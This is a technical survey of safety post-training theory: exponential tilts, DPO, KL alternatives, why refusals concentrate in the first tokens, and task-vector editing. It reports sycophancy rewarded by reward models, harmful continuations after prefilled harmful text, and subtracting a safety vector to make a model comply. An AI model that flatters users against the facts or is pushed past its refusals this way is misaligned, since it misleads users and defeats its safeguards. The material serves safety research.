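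They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then used a reward model to select the best of N sampled responses, which also reweights the original distribution. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The models were instructed to agree or correct when generating the responses used to measure the reward gap, so those responses may differ from what the models would have written without such instructions.

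Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction, measured by KL divergence, that makes the tilt no more sycophantic than the reference model. The corrected distribution is another tilt, with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward of agreeing responses. This correction is a projection that satisfies the Pythagorean identity for KL divergence. The penalty equals β times the log of the ratio of the average exponential weight of agreeing responses to that of corrective responses. They prove this result but do not train a model with the correction.

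A similar covariance formula holds for each step of training, even if the model never reaches the tilt. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, replace the exponential weight with the ratio of a response's probability after the step to its probability before. This gives the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait's average. The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. Over 100 updates, the summed covariances closely tracked the measured change in how far wrong hints swayed the model.

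The Price equation is an identity for a fixed behaviour, so this agreement mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate the covariance. The method measures the probability ratios without assuming that they follow a tilt.

### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

Solving the tilt for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln [p\*(y)/q(y)] + β ln Z

DPO uses this equation in reverse, treating β ln [p(y)/q(y)], computed from the model in training, as an implicit reward. The unknown term β ln Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two of them. DPO fits the implicit rewards to people's choices using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. In the example, a refusal scores 2 more than compliance, so 88% of people should prefer it. If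 they do, the DPO loss for this pair is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 2.

A model can fit preferences correctly and still give the worse response more often. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the optimal model's log-odds between two responses as the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model gives the worse response a much higher probability, that response remains more likely when β is large. In the example, the optimal model complies more often than it refuses whenever β is above 2.2.

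Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. This is only partly convincing, because the substitution behind DPO is an algebraic identity that holds whichever response the optimum favours. With unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a flexible enough language model, both methods still have the same optimum. But real datasets are finite and often contain a single judgement per pair. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling however wide the implicit reward gap becomes. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found implicit rewards drifting towards infinity in this way, with even preferred responses ending up near probability zero.

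Any distribution over whole responses is a tilt of any other, provided neither contains zeros, because setting the implicit reward to β ln [p(y)/q(y)] makes p the tilt of q. At the token level, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, prove a one-to-one correspondence that makes every language model optimal for some reward. A safety-trained model can therefore always be described as a tilt of its reference model. That description makes predictions only if researchers fix the reward before they look at the trained model, or show that one simple reward accounts for many responses.

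### Tilting whole responses and tilting tokens

The reward in RLHF is usually given for a finished response, but the model generates one token at a time. Suppose that in the example the first token is either "Sorry", with probability 0.20, or "Sure". "Sorry" always leads to a refusal. After "Sure", the second token determines whether the model half-answers (probability 0.375) or complies (0.625). Tilting each token's probability according to its immediate reward would leave the first token's probabilities unchanged, because neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" receives a reward by itself.

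The correct rule looks ahead. Define the value V of an unfinished response as β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of it. In this notation, Rafailov and colleagues show that for each token

β ln [p\*(token)/q(token)] = immediate reward + V(after the token) − V(before it)

In the example V is 0.31 before the first token, 1 after "Sorry" and −0.39 after "Sure". The log-ratio for "Sorry" is therefore (1 − 0.31)/0.5 = 1.39, which raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.80. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning over any fixed number of steps. Using the average future reward in place of V goes wrong in another way, because it ignores the fact that later tokens will be tilted too:

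| Tilt | Refuses | Half-answers | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, or each token by V | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Each token by its immediate reward | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Each token by average future reward | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Log-ratios are large at tokens that change the value sharply, often near the start of a response, but we cannot tell from them which token received the reward. Rafailov and colleagues explain that two token-level rewards have the same optimum if they differ only by a function of the text up to and including the token minus the same function of the text before it. For example, a developer could give the reward for refusing at "Sorry" or at the end of the refusal, and the optimal model would be the same.

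Mixing models token by token raises the same difficulty. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combined models tuned for different goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by taking weighted sums of their next-token logits. They worked with tokens because normalising over whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. Mixing the example's two models equally, token by token, gives (0.50, 0.31, 0.19), whereas the true geometric midpoint is (0.53, 0.29, 0.18). The gap is small here but may grow with longer responses. This also matters when researchers apply a small model's log-ratio to a larger model.

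### Replacing the KL penalty

The exponential comes from the choice of penalty. Shi and colleagues analysed a broad family called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio p(y)/q(y) over the reference model's responses. For a smooth, strongly convex f, the optimum and the reward determine each other:

p\*(y) = q(y) · (f′)⁻¹(r(y)/β − c) and r(y) = β f′(p\*(y)/q(y)) + βc

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The inverse of f′ is the slope of another convex function, the Legendre transform of f. The same construction links logits to probabilities in Bregman geometry. With f(x) = x ln x, the penalty is the usual KL(p‖q), the inverse of f′ is an exponential, and the optimum is the tilt.

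Swapping the two distributions in the penalty, to KL(q‖p), changes the shape. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum as βq(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ is larger than every reward. A third option is the chi-squared penalty, ½(x − 1)², which grows with the square of the ratio's distance from one. Its slope is finite at x = 0, so it can't always hold a probability above zero, and the formula then needs a cutoff there. With the example's rewards and β = 0.5, the penalties give:

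| Penalty | Refuses | Half-answers | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Chi-squared | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |

Under the chi-squared penalty, a finite reward can reduce the probability of compliance to zero. The change is then impossible to invert, because the earlier probability can't be recovered from zero. KL(q‖p) has the opposite effect and makes common responses hard to suppress. Reducing compliance to one in a million would take a reward of about −250,000, compared with −6.3 under the usual penalty. The developer's choice of penalty therefore partly determines whether a safety-trained model retains some chance of giving every harmful answer.

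Researchers disagree about whether another divergence would preserve variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls alternatives to the usual penalty a neglected remedy for models that lose diversity during reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues object that KL(q‖p), which many people expect to preserve all good responses, can also produce a concentrated optimum. The formula in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* supports them but shows that the reward lead that guarantees concentration differs greatly between the two divergences. A best response that starts at probability 0.20 is guaranteed to reach 0.999 with a lead of 8.3 times β under KL(p‖q) and 800 times β under KL(q‖p).

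### Bregman Safety Optimization

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use Bregman divergences for another purpose, to build training losses for safety. Bregman Safety Optimization starts from pairs of responses with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. It subtracts a constant C from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe response. With s = 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the odds between two responses under the optimal safe model are a product of three factors:

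p\*(y)/p\*(y′) = [q(y)/q(y′)] × [odds that people find y more helpful than y′]^(1/β) × exp(−C(s − s′)/β)

To apply this form to the running example, suppose people find compliance more helpful than refusal by three to one, and C = 3.1. The reference odds of compliance against refusal are 2.5, the helpfulness factor is 3² = 9, and the safety factor is about 0.002, so the final odds are about 0.046, or 1 to 22. The reference model and the helpfulness data both favour compliance, so the safety factor has to outweigh both.

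To turn the formula into a loss, Nguyen and colleagues rearrange it into two ratios. One is the odds that people would choose the less helpful response of a pair. The other, R, contains only the model's probabilities, the reference model's probabilities and the safety labels. The two agree for every pair exactly when the model is the optimal safe model. A Bregman divergence with convex function h measures the mismatch, and after the terms that training can't affect drop out, the loss for a pair is

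h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Every strictly convex h gives the same optimum, provided the model can represent it. The choice affects only how strongly each pair pulls on the weights:

| Function h | Pull at R = 1 | Pull at large R |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | levels off at 1 |
| KL-based (KLIEP) | 2 | R |
| Least squares (LSIF) | 4 | 2R² |
| Scaled Basu, with parameter λ | 0.5 | R^(1+λ)/4 |

When the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, R starts large and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two. Using the logistic function gives SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety margin had been a rule of thumb. Nguyen and colleagues preferred the scaled Basu function because it puts more emphasis on these safe-unsafe pairs without changing how strongly other pairs affect training.

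In practice they also edited the data, because a very large C made training unstable. If the more helpful response was unsafe and the other was safe, they swapped the labels, and they dropped pairs whose responses were both unsafe. The edited labels no longer record helpfulness, so the proof that the loss recovers the optimal safe model doesn't cover the version they trained.

The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. Separate 7-billion-parameter models scored helpfulness and harm. On both small models, the new loss beat SFT and three safety methods, including SafeDPO, on the two scores together, although its lead over SafeDPO in harmlessness was slight on the Qwen model. The best value of C was 30, out of eight tested from 5 to 50, and results worsened from 40 upwards.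 The best λ was 0.2, and both scores collapsed at 0.6 and above.

Under the loss formula with the best settings, a pair with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one starts training with R = e³⁰. Its pull is therefore about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair whose safety labels match. The team capped the gradient's size at 10. If their code follows the formula, this cap, rather than the convex function, probably determined the size of many steps. The results are encouraging for the method as a whole but weak evidence that one Bregman function is better than another.

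### How real training departs from the optimum

Developers rarely compute the tilt. They use algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Fan notes that these algorithms optimize substitutes for J. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes PPO as one approximate optimizer of the objective. The shortfall β KL(p‖p\*) would measure how far the model remains from the optimum, but calculating it requires Z, which a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate. A model also uses the same weights for all prompts, so it can't move to each prompt's optimum independently.

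Training without a KL penalty can still pass through tilts. In the replicator equation from population biology, each response's log-probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. Starting from q, the distribution after time t is proportional to q(y) exp(t r(y)), which is the tilt with β = 1/t, so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. Natural-gradient training, which corrects each step by the Fisher information, follows this equation exactly if the model can adjust every response's probability freely. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits depart from it because they also multiply each response's logit change by its probability, which makes rare responses move more slowly.

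*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same linear growth of log-ratios in idealised training without a penalty. It attributes collapse to reward maximisation itself, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove, and then only if carefully tuned. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence that real runs behave this way. It models GRPO training with a replicator-type equation, with a single learning constant fitted on one run, and predicts how behaviours will change from two quantities: how common each behaviour was after SFT and how far its rewards exceeded those of the alternatives. Together, these quantities predicted the outcome better than the SFT model's behaviour alone, which could change dramatically during reinforcement learning.

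Errors in the reward matter most for rare responses. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, assume for simplicity that training produces an exact tilt and consider a cheap substitute for human judgement that overrates a few bad responses. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's responses is bad, and the substitute scores the bad ones 1 point above good ones when they should score 1 point below. The substitute looks accurate on the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error of 0.004. Yet at β = 0.145, bad responses make up half of the tilted model's responses.

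In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the substitute with human labels reduced the problem when the labels covered outputs that the optimized model might come to favour, but not when they covered typical outputs. A developer who tests a safety reward only on typical responses from the reference model can therefore miss the errors that training will amplify most.

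## Where in a response does the change lie?

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so we can split the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its reference model by position. On harmful requests, the divergence is usually largest at the first few tokens. Several papers from 2026 try to explain this peak, and they disagree about whether ordinary safety training could extend the change to later tokens.

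### Splitting the divergence by position

The chain rule for KL divergence gives one term per token:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The average E is over beginnings that the trained model p produces. In the three-response example, the first token is "Sorry" or "Sure", and the second token after "Sure" leads to a half-answer or to compliance. Training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.20 to 0.80, so the first token contributes 0.83 nats. After "Sure", the two models differ by 0.38 nats, but the trained model produces "Sure" a fifth of the time, so the second token contributes 0.08 nats. The two contributions add up to the total of 0.91 nats.

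A position can therefore contribute little because the models' predictions are similar there or because the trained model rarely reaches it. Small contributions also add up over long responses. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses the chain rule to explain why training on long reasoning traces can shift a model's behaviour broadly.

### The peak at the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained chat versions. They took 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and generated harmful answers with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model to the base model at each token position in these answers. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher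 over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

Because the text was fixed, these measurements show how far the models differ once a harmful answer has begun, however rarely the chat model would start one. They are therefore not the terms of the chain rule. In the running example, this measurement for the second token is 0.38 nats, while the chain-rule term is 0.08 nats.

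The chat models also refused in very similar words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's responses with "I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training mostly had to make it start one. When a response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42% of the time, and this rose to 57% with 40 tokens. We would expect this if its later probabilities had stayed near those of the base model.

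A newer model shows a similar but less extreme profile. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.5 some twenty tokens later. The later positions had also changed, though less. Both figures include the effects of general chat training.

An early peak also appears outside safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with their base models, over responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The divergence was again largest at the opening and then fell sharply, whichever model had written the text. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the part of alignment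 that only restyles token choices. This part made up a large share of alignment, particularly for safety, but reasoning tasks also depended on deeper changes.

The choice of text affects which tokens appear to matter. *SafeSteer* (2026) selects safety-related tokens and concentrates training on them. With a window of one token, it selected only refusal openers such as "Sorry", while longer windows also included words explaining the refusal. When the base model wrote the text, the selected tokens were mostly line breaks, and safety became much worse.

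### Young's argument from harm information

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that the early peak is the optimal result of standard training. The analysis gives every finished response a harm score between 0 and 1 and minimises λ times the expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model. The argument has five steps:

1. Let hₜ be the expected harm after t tokens, averaged over the model's own continuations. The average of hₜ over the next token equals hₜ₋₁, which makes the sequence a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.
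2. The harm information at position t, written Iₜ, is the average squared change from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ. These changes are uncorrelated, so the values of Iₜ add up to the total variance of harm.
3. The gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions. The term for position t is the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of the log-probability of token t, averaged over beginnings. Changes in expected harm at other positions drop out because they average to zero.
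4. If the first k tokens settle how harmful the response is, hₜ no longer depends on the next token when t is greater than k. The covariance is then zero, and so is the harm gradient at every later position. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.
5. If later tokens still matter slightly, the squared gradient at position t is at most Iₜ times a bound on the Fisher information. For small λ, the KL divergence at that position is then at most of order λ²Iₜ.

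We can check this on the example by giving refusals a harm of 0, half-answers 0.5 and compliance 1. With λ = 4, the optimum is the trained model we already have. If training can adjust each position freely, the leading estimate of the KL divergence is ½λ²Iₜ:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Harm information before training | 0.106 | 0.047 |
| Estimated KL divergence (nats) | 0.85 | 0.38 |
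| Actual KL divergence (nats) | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Harm information after training | 0.058 | 0.008 |

The estimate for the first token is close, but the estimate for the second is almost five times too high, mainly because the trained model seldom produces "Sure". The second token's harm information falls for the same reason, so as training succeeds, it reduces its own signal at later positions. Qi and colleagues had given a similar explanation for the early peak. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning rarely samples responses that start harmfully, so it has few chances to penalise them.

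### How far the assumptions hold

Young's paper contains no experiments, so its usefulness depends on how well its assumptions describe real training. The assumption of a small λ affects the size of the estimates more than the main conclusion. With λ = 0.4, both estimates in the example are within 10% of the true values. For a strong penalty, we can use the token-level tilt. If harm is settled by some point in the response, no later token changes the value of the unfinished response, so the optimal model matches the reference model from that point on for any λ.

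A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the assumption of separate parameters for each position is false. Young considers shared weights in an appendix, where gradients from early positions change all the weights and so also change later probabilities, but in a way that is uncorrelated with harm. This version predicts a nonzero late divergence but no greater tendency to return to a refusal. The late divergence of about 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B is compatible with it, but a full test would also have to compare how often the two models return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

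The third assumption is that an early prefix determines how harmful the response is. This can't be strictly true of a softmax model if harm depends on the whole response, because every continuation has a positive probability and any refusal could in principle turn into compliance. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, showed that such a turn can also be likely. When they interrupted refusals at random points with a short harmful passage, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it continued harmfully more than 75% of the time.

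This result doesn't contradict the bound on the gradient, because harm information is an average over the model's own responses, and the model would almost never write such a passage itself. But it means the signal at later positions may be weak because training rarely includes partial responses whose harmfulness is still undecided, not because the opening has already determined it.

### Explanations from confidence and from gradient decay

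Lyu and colleagues attribute the early peak to what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has already taken. Suppose the base model gives the next token of a training response a probability above 1 − ε. The matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, which is also the Fisher information matrix for the logits, then has a total size below √(2ε). A nearly certain token therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient. For example, the base model already gives "cannot" a high probability after "I apologize, but I", so SFT changes that prediction little. They prove for both SFT and DPO that the probabilities of later tokens then stay close to those of the base model over a fixed number of training steps.

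The measured probabilities are too low for this proof. Lyu and colleagues used 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and computed the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals 1, which every softmax distribution satisfies. The proof also requires a learning rate so small that the weights can't move far in total.

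The mechanism may still explain part of the peak. In SFT, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it falls from nearly 1 for an unlikely opening word to 0.5 for a typical later word. This alone would weaken the signal at later positions but not make it negligible. The mechanism also doesn't depend on harm, so similar reasoning could apply to the early peak in mathematics training. Young's account could explain that peak only if the opening words largely determined whether the model would solve the problem.

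Bach and colleagues attribute the early peak to gradient decay. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger gradients, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through longer contexts. They define a gradient size for each position but report no measurements of it. The argument is also too general, because it would apply to pre-training, which uses the same next-token loss and still teaches models to predict tokens late in a text. Qi and colleagues did measure gradients by position, though in training that removes refusals. The gradients were largest at the first tokens, where the loss was also highest, which fits an explanation based on the model's confidence better than one based on context length.

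### Recovery penalties and late refusals

Young concludes that better optimization or more data can't make standard objectives produce deep alignment, and proposes adding a recovery penalty. It samples harmful beginnings from a separate distribution and penalises the model at each position for a low probability of tokens that start a refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimum is another exponential tilt:

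log-odds of recovery = log-odds under the base model + μγᵗ⁻¹

Here μ is the strength of the penalty and γ, at most 1, sets how quickly it fades with depth. If the base model would return to a refusal with a probability of one in a million, raising this to one half increases the log-odds by 13.8 and adds 6.2 nats of KL divergence at that position. Young therefore expects deeper alignment to reduce fluency or knowledge to some extent. However, the usual KL penalty averages over the model's own responses, so a large change after beginnings that the model almost never writes adds little to it.

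Qi and colleagues had already tried a practical counterpart of this penalty. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, together with ordinary refusals and harmless instructions. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions. They note that KL divergence doesn't measure whether this change makes a model safer, so they also tested the model's behaviour. When a response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the fine-tuned model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1% before the fine-tuning. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed.

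Lyu and colleagues compared three kinds of further training on the same chat model. The table gives the percentage of harmful continuations after harmful text of two lengths, placed either at the start of the response or inside a refusal:

| Training examples | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
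| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after a harmful passage inside a refusal | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

More training on ordinary refusals left the rates at 75% or above, as all three explanations predict. The other two methods worked best on the kind of text used in their training, so depth accounts for only part of their effect. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of Qi's paper, likewise said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust safety.

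Later positions may be easier to train than their output probabilities suggest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless responses more easily as the text grew longer. The classifier used the model's activations at an inserted marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, because activations at the generated words revealed much less. *First Token Matters* (2026) describes a related failure, in which reasoning models can lose their refusal behaviour as they begin to reason, even though information about the risk is still present internally.

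### Depth without late-refusal data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, provide evidence that safety training can reach later positions in a response without a new objective. They trained versions of three open 8- or 9-billion-parameter models that had no built-in safety behaviour. They used the ordinary DPO loss but ordered the training pairs from easy to hard in three stages, and each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference. None of the methods they compared added examples of late refusals.

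Across 200 harmful responses, training lowered the log-probability of each token between positions 20 and 100 by an average of 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less probable. Models trained with the staged version were also less likely to continue harmfully when a response began with harmful text. On Qwen3-8B, this happened in 23.5% of cases instead of 60.0%.

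Young's theorem covers expected harm over the model's own responses, whereas DPO trains on fixed harmful responses and can lower the probability of any token in them. Because the DPO loss on finite data sets no minimum probability for a rejected response, training can push later tokens well below their optimal probabilities. Changing the reference model at each stage also lets the final model move further from the original. The results show that DPO can affect later positions, though perhaps only by moving the model further than the KL-regularized optimum would.

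The peak in divergence can also move. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. They compared the model before and after training, under the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. One of their two rewards checks only the decision and whether a reply follows, so Young's condition holds almost by construction for that reward.

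*SAVeR²* rewards safe reasoning, a harmless overall response, consistency between reasoning and answer, and useful advice, so no single early decision earns the full reward. If Young's account is right, later positions should also receive a training signal.

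## When does adding a task vector act like tilting the distribution?

Developers can edit a model's weights without further training by adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors. If the step is small enough, adding a task vector exponentially tilts the output distribution, with a reward and a KL divergence that we can calculate in advance. Larger steps need not have such a simple effect. Most of the disagreement is about whether real safety vectors are small enough.

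### Task arithmetic

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues proposed editing a model by changing its weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + ατ, where τ is a task vector and α is a scale chosen on held-out data. A negative α should remove a behaviour, and adding several task vectors should combine skills.

Subtracting their toxic task vector from GPT-2 Large cut toxic samples from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely affected ordinary text. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 16.4 to 16.9, so the average token lost only 0.03 nats of log-probability. Training the model directly to raise its loss on toxic comments eliminated toxic samples but pushed perplexity above ten billion. For addition, they used CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. Models built by adding two task vectors reached on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialised models, and the best model with all eight vectors reached 91.2%.

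### From weights to log-probabilities

Let q be the reference model's output distribution and g(y) the gradient of ln q(y) with respect to the weights. The link to tilting takes four steps:

1. To first order, the edited model's log-probabilities are ln p(y) ≈ ln q(y) + α τ · g(y).
2. Exponentiating and renormalising gives p(y) = q(y) exp(α r(y)) / Z, with the implicit reward r(y) = τ · g(y). This is an exponential tilt with β = 1/α.
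3. Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so g averages to zero over the reference model's responses. The reward therefore has mean zero and variance τᵀFτ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the weights.
4. The KL divergence of a small tilt is half the variance of the change in log-probability, so KL ≈ ½α² τᵀFτ.

The quantity τᵀFτ is the squared Fisher length of the task vector, and like F it depends on the choice of prompts.

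Calling the edited model a tilt is informative here because the gradient determines the reward before any edit to the weights, and the reward is the same at every α.

Suppose this held exactly, and the safety vector in the three-response example had rewards of 2 for refusing, 0 for half-answering and −2 for complying (a shared constant makes no difference). Scaling the vector would give:

| α | Refuses | Half-answers | Complies | KL from reference | ½α² τᵀFτ |
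|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.22 |
| −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1.47 | 4.88 |

Subtracting the vector from the reference model reverses the tilt and raises compliance from 50% to 92%. The KL formula in the last column is already off by 60% at α = −0.5, although the tilt in this table is exact. The formula can therefore fail at values of α where the tilt still holds.

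Adding two task vectors adds their rewards, so it multiplies their tilts. If fine-tuning on medical text produced a vector with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, adding the full safety vector would give net rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the model would refuse 53% of the time instead of 80%. The KL divergence produced by the sum includes a cross term, τ₁ᵀFτ₂, which is the covariance of the two rewards. This term can be nonzero even when the task vectors are orthogonal, because two vectors that change entirely different weights can both make refusals more likely. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls near-orthogonality of task vectors critical for addition.

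Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models would give q(y) exp(½r₁ + ½r₂), which is proportional to the geometric mixture √(p₁p₂). In a language model, this mixing would apply to each next-token distribution, so the result would be close to, but not the same as, a geometric mixture of whole responses. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) derives the same mixture from the logits of two models. That method requires running both models, whereas weight averaging produces a single model.

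### The second-order error

The next term of the expansion is

ln p(y) = ln q(y) + α r(y) + ½α² h(y) + …, where h(y) = τᵀH(y)τ

and H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of ln q(y). An exact tilt also has a second-order term, which comes from ln Z and is the same for every response. Only differences in h between responses bend the path away from a tilt.

A developer usually has the fine-tuned model and can measure its log-ratios directly. Multiplying a measured log-ratio by α then predicts the effect of the scaled vector. This prediction is correct at α = 0 and α = 1, and elsewhere it misses by ½α(α − 1)h. Suppose adding the full vector raises the log-odds of refusal against compliance by 4, of which 3 comes from the first-order term and 1 from the second, so that h = 2:

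| α | Predicted change in log-odds | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| −1 | −4 | −2 |

Doubling or negating the vector causes an error of h, eight times the error from halving it. Negation is inaccurate because the first-order term changes sign but the second-order term does not. For an average of two fine-tuned models, the error relative to the geometric mixture is one eighth of δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference between their weights. Two models that are close to each other can therefore be averaged with little error, even if both are far from the reference. Adding two task vectors introduces the interaction term τ₁ᵀHτ₂, which testing each vector separately can't reveal.

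In an extreme case, subtracting a task vector has the same effect as adding it. This happens when a logit depends on the product of two weights that both start at zero, because reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. LoRA's update BA is also a product, so negating both B and A leaves it unchanged, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. Task arithmetic with LoRA therefore has to scale the product BA rather than both factors.

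Scaling down a task vector also differs from training with a lower learning rate. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) expands the weight change from a series of gradient steps into an accumulated gradient term and a correction for how earlier steps change later gradients. Halving the task vector halves both terms, while halving the learning rate halves the first and quarters the second. Adding half a safety vector therefore only approximates safety training at half the learning rate.

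### Does fine-tuning stay in the linear range?

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the first-order term explains task arithmetic. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks, then put the resulting vectors into a linearised model, which keeps only the first-order term. With all eight vectors added, average accuracy was:

| Model | Before editing | Ordinary model | Same vectors, linearised model | Fine-tuned while linearised |
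|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (ViT-B/32) | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 76.5% |
| Largest (ViT-L/14) | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% | 88.5% |

The first-order term alone produced 38% of the gain in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, so ordinary fine-tuning had left the linear range. The last column comes from tangent-space fine-tuning, which trains the linearised model. That model's logits are exactly linear in the weights, and its task vectors combined best. Linearisation also helped negation. On the smallest model, subtracting a vector cut accuracy on the unwanted task to 24.0% in the ordinary model and 14.8% in the linearised one, with similar accuracy on a control task. We would expect this if the second-order term works against negation.

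Since addition worked well outside the linear range, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for a weaker condition. They call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector changes its outputs only on that task's own inputs, however many other vectors are added. This held approximately near the pre-trained weights but deteriorated once the coefficients exceeded 1. Randomly initialised models lacked the property, and the smallest reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks after fine-tuning but only 5.5% after addition. Successful addition is therefore evidence that the vectors have separate effects, but it isn't evidence of a tilt, because weight disentanglement allows the outputs on each task's inputs to depend on α in any way.

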